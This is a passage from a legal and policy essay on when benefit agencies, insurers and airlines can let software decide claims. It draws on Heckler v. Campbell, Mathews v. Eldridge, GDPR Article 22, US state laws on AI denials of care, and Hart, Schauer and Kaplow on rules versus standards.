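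The yearly reviews have already gone wrong. In August 2026 the ministry confirmed that it had wrongly suspended some payments because staff could not keep up with the paperwork, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). Thousands of pensioners and veterans had also missed a winter heating payment because the drafters had left it off the list of payments exempt from suspension. A review found NZ$2.5 million in payment errors, according to the headline of the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* (2026). Changing "may" to "must" had made this omission riskier, because nobody could choose not to suspend a payment.

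### Questions a general rule can settle

In American law, whether a machine made the decision matters less than whether the agency had to consider the person individually. The leading case, *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), is about a table printed on paper. Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid, claimed disability benefits because of a back condition and high blood pressure. A hearing judge found that she could no longer do her old job but could still do light work. That left the question of whether there were enough other jobs for someone like her.

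The Social Security Administration used to ask employment experts this question in each case, and similar claimants got different answers. Its 1979 guidelines replaced the experts with a table, usually called the grid, that determines whether a person is disabled based on their remaining capacity, age, education and work experience. These are its results for someone who has a limited education, can read and write, and did unskilled work in the past.

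| The most demanding work the person can do | Age 45–49 | Age 50–54 | Age 55–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedentary | not disabled | disabled | disabled |
| Light | not disabled | not disabled | disabled |
| Medium | not disabled | not disabled | not disabled |

The agency found Campbell "not disabled". An appeals court said the agency had to name particular jobs she could do, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It accepted that the law requires the agency to assess each claimant's abilities individually. But the number of jobs available to people with given abilities does not depend on the individual claimant, so the agency could settle it once by regulation instead of at every hearing.

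The grid decides the last step, but the earlier steps still require a good deal of judgement. Light work means lifting up to 20 pounds and often standing for most of the day, while sedentary work means lifting no more than 10 pounds and mostly sitting. If the judge had found that Campbell could manage only sedentary work, she would have counted as disabled under the same table. No instrument measures how long someone with a bad back can stand, so the judge has to estimate it from medical notes and the claimant's own account of the pain. This helps explain why examiners who use the same grid can have such different approval rates.

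Officials also use judgement when a case does not fit the grid. The grid is only a guide when the main problem is something other than strength, such as depression or poor eyesight. Officials may treat someone within a few months of the next age group as if they had reached it. Claimants can also present evidence that the grid's assumptions do not hold for them.

The test under Section 35a is whether a decision as a whole contains discretion. *Heckler* allows an agency to divide the decision, settling some questions by rule and leaving the others to a person. This approach suits benefit claims better because most contain both kinds of question.

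### Hearings before the money stops

Even when a rule is valid, the US Constitution may entitle people to a hearing on whether the agency has their facts right. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had been stopping welfare payments before holding hearings. The Supreme Court ruled that recipients must get a hearing before payments stop, with notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and to question witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker. An eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting to prove the mistake.

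Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court refused to extend this to disability benefits. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The court thought that the private interest was weaker than in *Goldberg*, because disability benefits don't depend on poverty. It also thought that the risk of error was lower, because written medical reports decide most cases. The claimant could have a full hearing later and recover the missed payments, but a decision from that hearing could take more than a year. According to Justice Brennan's dissent, George Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

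The court did no arithmetic, but a simple version shows how the factors interact. A hearing is worth holding if

```
reduction in the error rate × harm of an error > cost of the hearing
```

Suppose 4 percent of an agency's decisions to stop payments are wrong, a hearing would catch half of those mistakes, each mistake does 4,000 of harm, and a hearing costs 200. The hearing prevents 0.02 × 4,000 = 80 of harm on average, so it isn't worth its cost. If the agency switches to software that averages people's wages and is wrong 40 percent of the time, the same hearing prevents 800 of harm on average, which is more than it costs. A procedure that was adequate for the old system can therefore be inadequate for the new one, even if the law and the benefit stay the same. The agency needs to know its error rate to make this calculation, and it can't learn that rate from appeals alone.

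In 2016, a federal court in Idaho applied due process directly to a formula the state used to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. The court found the formula so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of help, and ordered the state to fix it. An agency cannot defend such a formula by citing *Heckler*, because that decision allows general rules only if they are not arbitrary.

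### When a person really decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) describes it as a ban with exceptions, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Legislation can also authorise such decisions if it protects people's rights, and benefit agencies mostly rely on this exception. People must usually be able to give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

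In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice largely stopped companies from avoiding the rule on "solely" automated decisions by calculating a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman who then failed to get a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had decided. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the other party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no remedy, because the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would say it hadn't made the decision.

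By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as a decision if an office almost always stops a payment when the score is high. An office whose investigators often reject the score can better argue that a person makes the decision, but it would need records of how often they reject it.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of which personal data the check had used and how. Sending her the formula would not be enough if she could not understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

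Since July 2020, French law has voided an authority's decision based on an algorithm if the notice does not disclose the algorithm's use. Mrs Ratatouille would therefore win in France without having to show that she qualified for the bonus. Maximilien Lanna, who wrote the French part of *Case 1*, adds that if authorities cannot explain a machine-learning system, they can use it only to support a human decision.

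The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, replaced the general restriction on automated decisions with permission to make them, as long as people are informed and can make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The new rules came into force in February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a signature from someone who never opened the file should not count.

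The old restriction still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so the relaxation matters more for a claim about a stolen car than for one about a disability. It also changes less for benefits, where the law already let computers make decisions. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 permits this but presumes that a person is responsible for the computer, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. Counsel argues that full automation with little oversight could breach that condition. It quotes a minister's statement in March 2025 that the benefits department's automated processes had handled 44.46 million claims.

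### Refusals

Some laws and agencies let software approve claims but not refuse them. For payments such as the Scottish Child Payment, Scotland automates only decisions that favour the claimant, according to the government page *Automated decision making*, archived in August 2023. The EU's Court of Justice came close to this principle in a 2020 case about French surveillance of phone and internet data, when it required a person to re-examine any automated match before the authorities acted against someone. Leonardo Parona, in the EU part of *Case 1*, thinks the principle is also relevant to refused benefits, but the court has not yet ruled on such a case.

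Several US states have passed laws about refusals of medical care. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarises five of them, all in effect by July 2026.

| State | Limit on refusing care | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| California | Software can't be the sole means of refusing, delaying or changing care; a qualified clinician must decide medical necessity | January 2025 |
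| Texas | AI can't make adverse decisions about medical necessity; it may do administrative work and detect fraud | September 2025 |
| Maryland | Software must take the patient's own history and circumstances into account | October 2025 |
| Nebraska | AI output can't be the sole basis for a refusal, and insurers must disclose that they use it | January 2026 |
| Arizona | A health professional must independently review a request before the insurer refuses it | July 2026 |

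The word "sole" leaves the same loophole here as in the GDPR, because an insurer whose doctors sign batches of denials can argue that the software was not the sole basis for them. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial would find it harder to meet Arizona's requirement for an independent review, and Texas bars AI from the decision altogether. Few insurers admit to using AI to deny requests, which is the practice these laws target. In a survey of 93 insurers by their state regulators' association, 68 percent of those selling individual health cover used or were considering AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 12 percent to deny them.

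Federal law keeps these state laws from reaching many patients. States cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover well over half of Americans with insurance through work. They also cannot regulate coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage. A federal rule that has applied there since January 2024 allows insurers to use algorithms but requires them to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a doctor or other suitable professional review any denial made on medical grounds. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal any state law, so insurers still have to obey these five unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

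### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and design for human oversight. Authorities that use them must assess the effect on people's rights, and someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for an explanation. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

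The Act covers less of this field than its list suggests. The word "essential" is open to interpretation, and Parona thinks Mrs Ratatouille's bonus would not qualify. In insurance, the high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health policies, but not AI that decides claims. A program that refuses to pay for a patient's operation may therefore not count as high-risk.

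The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Most systems that pay European benefits are of this kind. Robodebt was too, so the Act probably would not have applied to it at all.

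## When a checkable rule can replace judgement

An agency that may lawfully automate a decision still has to work out whether it should. The argument for replacing an official with a rule has four premises:

1. An office should decide like cases alike.
2. Rules do this better than people.
3. Somebody can check the facts that matter.
4. What the rule misses does less harm than the variation it removes.

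The premises for automating decisions can be true of one benefit and false of another, but people usually argue for or against automation in general.

### What makes two cases alike

No two claimants are identical, so the premise "decide like cases alike" means nothing until someone chooses which features count. Robodebt treated everyone with the same yearly wage the same way, whether they had worked all year or lost their job in July. The objection that consistency is worth nothing by itself, and that a rule only moves the dispute to the choice of features, is mostly right. But some differences should never count, such as which examiner the computer assigned or which politician lives in the village. The premise is therefore a good reason to remove luck and favouritism, though it doesn't show that any particular rule uses the right features.

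In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) explains that every rule is a generalisation that serves some purpose imperfectly. A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also bars a careful 15-year-old (it is over-inclusive) and lets a reckless 17-year-old drive (it is under-inclusive). An official who used the age as a rule of thumb would test the 15-year-old and grant a licence, but one who follows it as a rule refuses, even when refusing does nothing for road safety. For Schauer, a generalisation is a rule only to the extent that officials follow it in such cases. By that definition, a program follows rules more strictly than any clerk, since a clerk can make exceptions.

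### Vehicles in the park

The main difficulty with the claim that rules produce more consistent decisions than people do is that someone still has to decide how to apply the rules. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a park that bans vehicles. A car is plainly a vehicle, but someone has to decide whether bicycles, roller skates and a child's electric toy car count. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges of a rule "open texture". The American lawyer Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little, and asked about a wartime truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's insistence that the wording of a rule can never settle a case by itself.

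A programmer might define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. Ten park keepers would then agree that the toy car is banned. Hart replies that the council would have decided about toys without thinking about them. He argues that legislators cannot avoid this, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and often don't know what they want until a case comes up. A council that bans cars has chosen quiet over driving, but it has not yet weighed quiet against children's play. Fixing the definition early settles that question "in advance, but also in the dark". Brian Bix argues in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that Hart's argument is mainly about policy, not the nature of words. If so, neither better drafting nor software that understands language perfectly can answer it.

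Hart objected to fixing some questions early, but he thought that rules govern large parts of life well. They work when one feature matters so much that few circumstances would change anyone's mind. The law can forbid killing, for example, because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. Rules also work when people mainly need to do the same thing, like driving on one side of the road. But the law can only require drivers to take "reasonable care", because the right precaution depends on what they would sacrifice by taking it. Stopping to look usually means only a short delay, but that delay matters if a passenger is bleeding to death. Officials who apply a standard like this face the same doubtful cases as officials who apply a rule, and they also disagree with one another about them.

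*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) points out that thousands of hand-written rules can interact in ways nobody can follow, and can discriminate when applied to real data, even if the system uses no machine learning. Such a system will still give like cases the same verdict. Rules are more consistent than people, but consistency doesn't ensure that decisions are understandable or fair.

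### Facts that leave no record

Many facts that matter to a claim, such as how long someone with a bad back can stand, are not written down anywhere. An office that considers only the facts it can check will apply a different test from the one in the statute.

When no checkable rule can settle a question, a legislature can replace it with one that a rule can settle. Jamaica did this when it bought a catastrophe bond that pays when a storm meets a set trigger. It could accept the basis risk, the chance that a damaging storm would miss the trigger, because it had other money for such storms. A bricklayer who fails a points test for incapacity usually has no other insurance. Changing the question is therefore fair for some decisions, but for others it only hides the fact that nobody can check what matters.

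### Six mistakes in a thousand or ten

Schauer defends the last premise by comparing error rates. Suppose a procedure that follows rules makes six mistakes in a thousand cases, and one that lets officials set the rules aside makes ten, because officials sometimes misjudge what justice requires. He asks whether it can be immoral to prefer the first procedure. He compares critics who reject a rule after one absurd result to someone who rolls a double six on the first throw of two dice and concludes that twelve is more likely than seven.

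The comparison assumes that the mistakes are equally bad. If each of the rule's six mistakes costs someone 4,000 and each of the officials' ten costs 1,000, the rule does 24,000 of harm and the officials do 10,000. Schauer allows for this in a footnote, where he multiplies frequency by harm. A rule's mistakes also fall on the same people every time. The family with a large house and no income will fail a test based on possessions again next year, while someone who drew a strict examiner may draw a lenient one. But officials' mistakes can also keep falling on the same people, as Pakistani families outside the politician's clan found. Nobody can say in general which kind of mistake does more harm. Schauer says that the answer varies with the country, the period and the institution, so an office has to measure both.

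Schauer also describes a conflict that measurement cannot resolve. An official who sees a rule producing an unjust result has good reason to depart from it, but the system's designer, who knows that officials depart wrongly more often than rightly, has good reason to stop them. One of his suggestions is to punish only mistaken departures, but severely, so that officials break the rule only when they are almost certain they are right. Software removes the official who might have disobeyed, so designers who want absurd results to reach a person have to write the flags that send them there.

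### What a rule costs

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the cost of settling a norm's content in advance, with a rule, to the cost of settling it afterwards, with a standard. A rule usually costs more to set up but less to apply to each case, so it is more likely to cost less overall when there are many cases.

Suppose a rule costs 2,000,000 to write and 2 per case to apply, while a standard costs 100,000 and 40. For n cases the totals are:

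```
rule:      2,000,000 +  2 × n
standard:    100,000 + 40 × n
```

The rule costs 1,900,000 more to write than the standard but saves 38 per case, so it is cheaper above 1,900,000 / 38 = 50,000 cases. A scheme with 2 million claims would spend 6 million on the rule and just over 80 million on the standard.

This leaves out mistakes. Suppose each mistake does 1,000 of harm and officials applying the standard get 3 percent of cases wrong. Mistakes then add an average of 30 per case, which raises the average cost under the standard from 40 to 70.

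| Cases the rule gets wrong | Cost per case under the rule | Rule is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | about 32,800 cases |
| 3% | 32 | 50,000 cases |
| 5% | 52 | about 105,600 cases |
| 7% | 72 | never |

In the last row the rule loses money on every case, so a larger scheme increases the loss. An agency that looked only at its own budget would miss this, because staff and programming costs favour the rule above 50,000 cases in all four rows. When a mistake does 1,000 of harm, the rule can be up to 3.8 percentage points less accurate than the officials and still pay for itself in a large enough scheme, but that margin falls to less than one point when a mistake does 4,000 of harm.

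Kaplow also separates when lawmakers settle the law's content from how detailed that content is. Much over- and under-inclusion comes from too little detail, and an agency can pay for more. Suppose the agency spends another 1,000,000 adding exceptions to the rule that gets 5 percent of cases wrong. This reduces the error rate to 3.5 percent and raises the cost of applying the rule from 2 to 3 per case. Each case now costs 38, including the cost of errors. The detailed rule is cheaper than the standard above about 90,600 cases, a lower volume than the simple rule needed, and the simple rule is no longer the cheapest option at any volume. However, claimants have to read the exceptions to find out where they stand.

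### Four kinds of uncertainty

A 58-year-old bricklayer with a bad back claims a benefit for people who cannot work. The official who opens the file may be unsure about four things.

| Unsure about | In the bricklayer's case | What would help | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Did he have the operation he mentions? | Better data, such as the hospital's record | Whether the record is right |
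| A prediction | Will he recover within a year? | A better model, which narrows the odds | Whether he is the exception |
| What a word means | Are two hours a day at a kitchen table "work"? | A new law or a binding ruling | Cases that nobody foresaw |
| What is fair | Should a man of 58 have to retrain? | A new law can fix an answer, such as "not after 55" | Whether the answer is right |

Better data can make the operation fully checkable, because anyone who opens the record will find the same entry. A prediction can be only partly checked. If a model puts a man's chance of recovery at 30 percent, anyone can rerun it and compare the score with a cut-off, and after some years the agency can test whether the scores were calibrated. But on the day of the decision nobody can check whether he will recover. The later test can also mislead. If the agency stops his benefit because the model predicts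 recovery, he may go back to work in pain because he has no money, and the prediction will look correct.

A language model can estimate how most lawyers would read the word "work". That is useful evidence, but only a court or legislature can make one reading binding. Once it has, the question becomes factual, such as how many hours the claimant can sit. A new law can also replace a question about fairness with a checkable rule, such as an age limit of 55, but someone who thinks 50 would be fairer still has the same reasons for thinking so.

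In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett expect machines to make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, and software would translate it into a huge catalogue of "micro-directives", simple commands for every possible situation. This could work well when lawmakers know what they want and lack only the facts. It doesn't solve Hart's second difficulty, that lawmakers may not have decided what they want. If a parliament has never decided how much it would spend to spare people of 58 from retraining, the catalogue must still contain an answer, and members may never notice that they have adopted it.

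### What a rewritten standard loses

Suppose an agency cancels debts that would cause "serious hardship", then replaces that test with "savings below 500". A woman who has saved 600 for her mother's funeral next week no longer qualifies, while a student with 100 in the bank does, even though his parents pay his rent. But different officials will now reach the same decision in each case, and claimants can tell beforehand whether to apply.

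It also can no longer take account of a reason that nobody listed. Under the old wording, officials could recognise a new kind of hardship and their colleagues could follow their example, but the figure of 500 stays the same until someone amends it. The woman could once argue that paying the debt would mean cancelling the funeral, and an official had to answer, but now they can discuss only her bank balance.

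Hart describes a way to reduce what is lost when a rule replaces judgement. A legislature sets a standard, such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, and a specialist body studies each industry and writes rules for it. The specialists know the cases, and they can revise the rules without a new statute. The American disability grid was made this way.

### Gaming published criteria

Once claimants know the test, some will arrange to pass it. Whether that matters depends on how hard that is. Nobody can change a child's date of birth or the air pressure in a hurricane, so publishing tests based on them does no harm. But claimants can now produce letters and statements with little effort. The blogger varunprajan describes a landlord in Brooklyn who demanded personal and professional references in 2023. Writing them would once have taken several people's time, but ChatGPT wrote them from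 a few facts in minutes. An agency that asks for a letter about hardship can no longer assume that anyone spent much time on it.

Sharp cut-offs make it more profitable to game a rule. If a benefit of 400 stops when monthly income reaches 1,500, someone who earns 1,510 in March can keep the whole 400 by asking their employer to pay 11 of it in April. If the benefit falls by 0.50 for every 1.00 earned above a lower threshold, the same delay adds only 5.50 to the March benefit and may take it off the April benefit. The gradual reduction is harder to explain, but people gain little by gaming it.

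Keeping the criteria secret, the other common defence against gaming, also stops honest claimants from finding mistakes, and insiders tend to learn the criteria anyway. An agency can instead publish the conditions for entitlement and rely on random audits, which nobody can game even if they know how many files the auditors will open. Giving officials discretion doesn't prevent gaming either, because a claimant can rehearse a story for them.

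Payers also game criteria. Under the new European rules on flight delays, if an airline reschedules a flight at least 14 days ahead, the delay is measured from the new time. An airline that expects to run late could therefore publish a slower timetable and owe less, even though no passenger would arrive earlier.

### Six conditions for an automatic verdict

An office can reasonably let a program issue a verdict when:

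- the people who apply the condition agree on what it means
- the evidence exists, and the claimant can see and correct it
- the measured fact tracks the purpose closely enough that the rule's mistakes do no more harm than the officials' mistakes and costs would
- changing the measured fact costs more than it gains
- exceptions are rare, or the program can recognise and flag them
- somebody notices mistakes, and the office can undo the harm.

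The office should decide separately for approvals and denials whether a checkable rule can replace judgement, because the harm from a mistake and the chance of noticing it differ. The table shows how the conditions apply to six decisions.

| Decision | Automatic approval | Automatic denial | For a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-delay compensation | Over three hours late, and the airline offers no excuse | Three hours late or less | The airline's excuse |
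| Universal child benefit | Registered child, one resident claimant | Child above the age limit | Births abroad, rival claims |
| Means-tested aid | Recent income record below the limit | Income above the limit, once the claimant has confirmed the figure | Missing or disputed records, self-employment |
| Work incapacity | A short list of diagnoses that almost always rule out work | Failure of a non-medical condition, such as the contribution record | Everything else |
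| Medical necessity | Request matches the published criteria | None | Every other request |
| Hardship waiver | A few documented events | None | Every other request |

#### Flight delays

*Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) revises the compensation that airlines owe passengers. SkyRefund, a company that pursues such claims, says in its post *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026) that the regulation entered into force on 22 October 2026 and that most of it applies from 23 October 2027. A passenger who arrives more than three hours late can claim €250 for a journey of up to 1,500 kilometres, €400 for a longer journey within the EU or any other journey of up to 3,500 kilometres, and €600 for the rest. The airline may halve the €600 if the delay is no more than four hours.

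Passengers don't have to prove a loss. Someone who missed a wedding gets the same amount as someone who lost only time, which is tolerable for a modest sum meant to compensate for lost time. The airline knows who was on board, how far they flew and when they landed, so a program could pay everyone at once. The regulation nevertheless requires passengers to request payment within nine months, though the airline must send them instructions within 96 hours. On a 180-seat flight of 1,200 kilometres, the airline owes €45,000 if everybody asks and €18,000 if 40 percent do. Passengers refused boarding against their will are paid within seven days without having to ask, which shows that automatic payment is possible.

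The difficult part is deciding whether the airline has a valid excuse. It owes nothing if it proves that extraordinary circumstances caused the delay and that "all reasonable measures" would not have prevented it. An annex lists such circumstances, including natural disasters and some strikes, but the list is open, and many entries apply only if the event was "incompatible with the safe operation of the flight". Parliament had wanted a closed list, according to EPRS (2026), its research service. That would have been better for automation, and the drawback would have been small, since an airline would only occasionally have paid a few hundred euros per passenger for an event that nobody had thought of. Even with a closed list, someone would still have to judge whether reasonable measures could have prevented the delay. If a storm shuts an airport in the morning and the same aircraft is four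 hours late that evening, for example, someone has to decide whether the airline should have had a spare aircraft.

#### Benefits and treatment

Universal child benefit meets the conditions best. A child's age is unambiguous and usually in the register, and an office can correct a wrongful denial with back payments. When separated parents both claim, however, a person may need to determine who looks after the child.

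Whether a rule can decide a claim for means-tested aid depends on the quality of the income record. A program can approve a claim from a recent payroll return that covers the right month. Before it denies a claim, it should show the claimant the income figure, the month, the employer and what will happen if they confirm the figure. Robodebt did not give people all of this information. If the claimant does not answer, the program should flag the claim, because the figure has not been confirmed.

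Decisions about work incapacity involve all four uncertainties, and refused claimants may lose their home while they wait, which back payments do not undo. A program can still handle parts of the decision, such as checking contribution records. Once a person has judged what the claimant is able to do, the program can also use a table like the American grid to determine whether enough jobs exist.

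What counts as medically necessary depends on the patient, and a mistake may be irreversible. Automating approvals is safer than automating denials, provided that doctors write the criteria and auditors sample the approved claims for treatment that patients did not need. An insurer can also let software deny a claim because the policy had expired, since this requires checking a date rather than making a medical judgement.

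#### The hardship waiver

A waiver exists for people whom the other rules treat badly in ways the drafters did not foresee. Limiting it to a fixed list of grounds would therefore defeat its purpose. A program can grant some requests, such as when hospital records show that a claimant was an inpatient on the day of a deadline, but it should never refuse a request because the reason is not on a list.

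Hart compares the law to a promise to visit a friend, which we may break if someone falls dangerously ill. We still have a duty to keep promises, even though nobody can list every such excuse. As Hart puts it, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." A benefit scheme can likewise rely almost entirely on fixed conditions and let an official make exceptions that nobody listed in advance.

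The official's decisions can also improve the rule. If 300 people a year get a waiver because their wages arrived late, the agency should change the income test so that later claimants don't have to ask. Schauer distinguishes applying a rule from revising it. A caseworker may excuse one claimant, but whoever has authority over the rule should decide whether to excuse everyone in the same position. They can do that only if caseworkers record their reasons.
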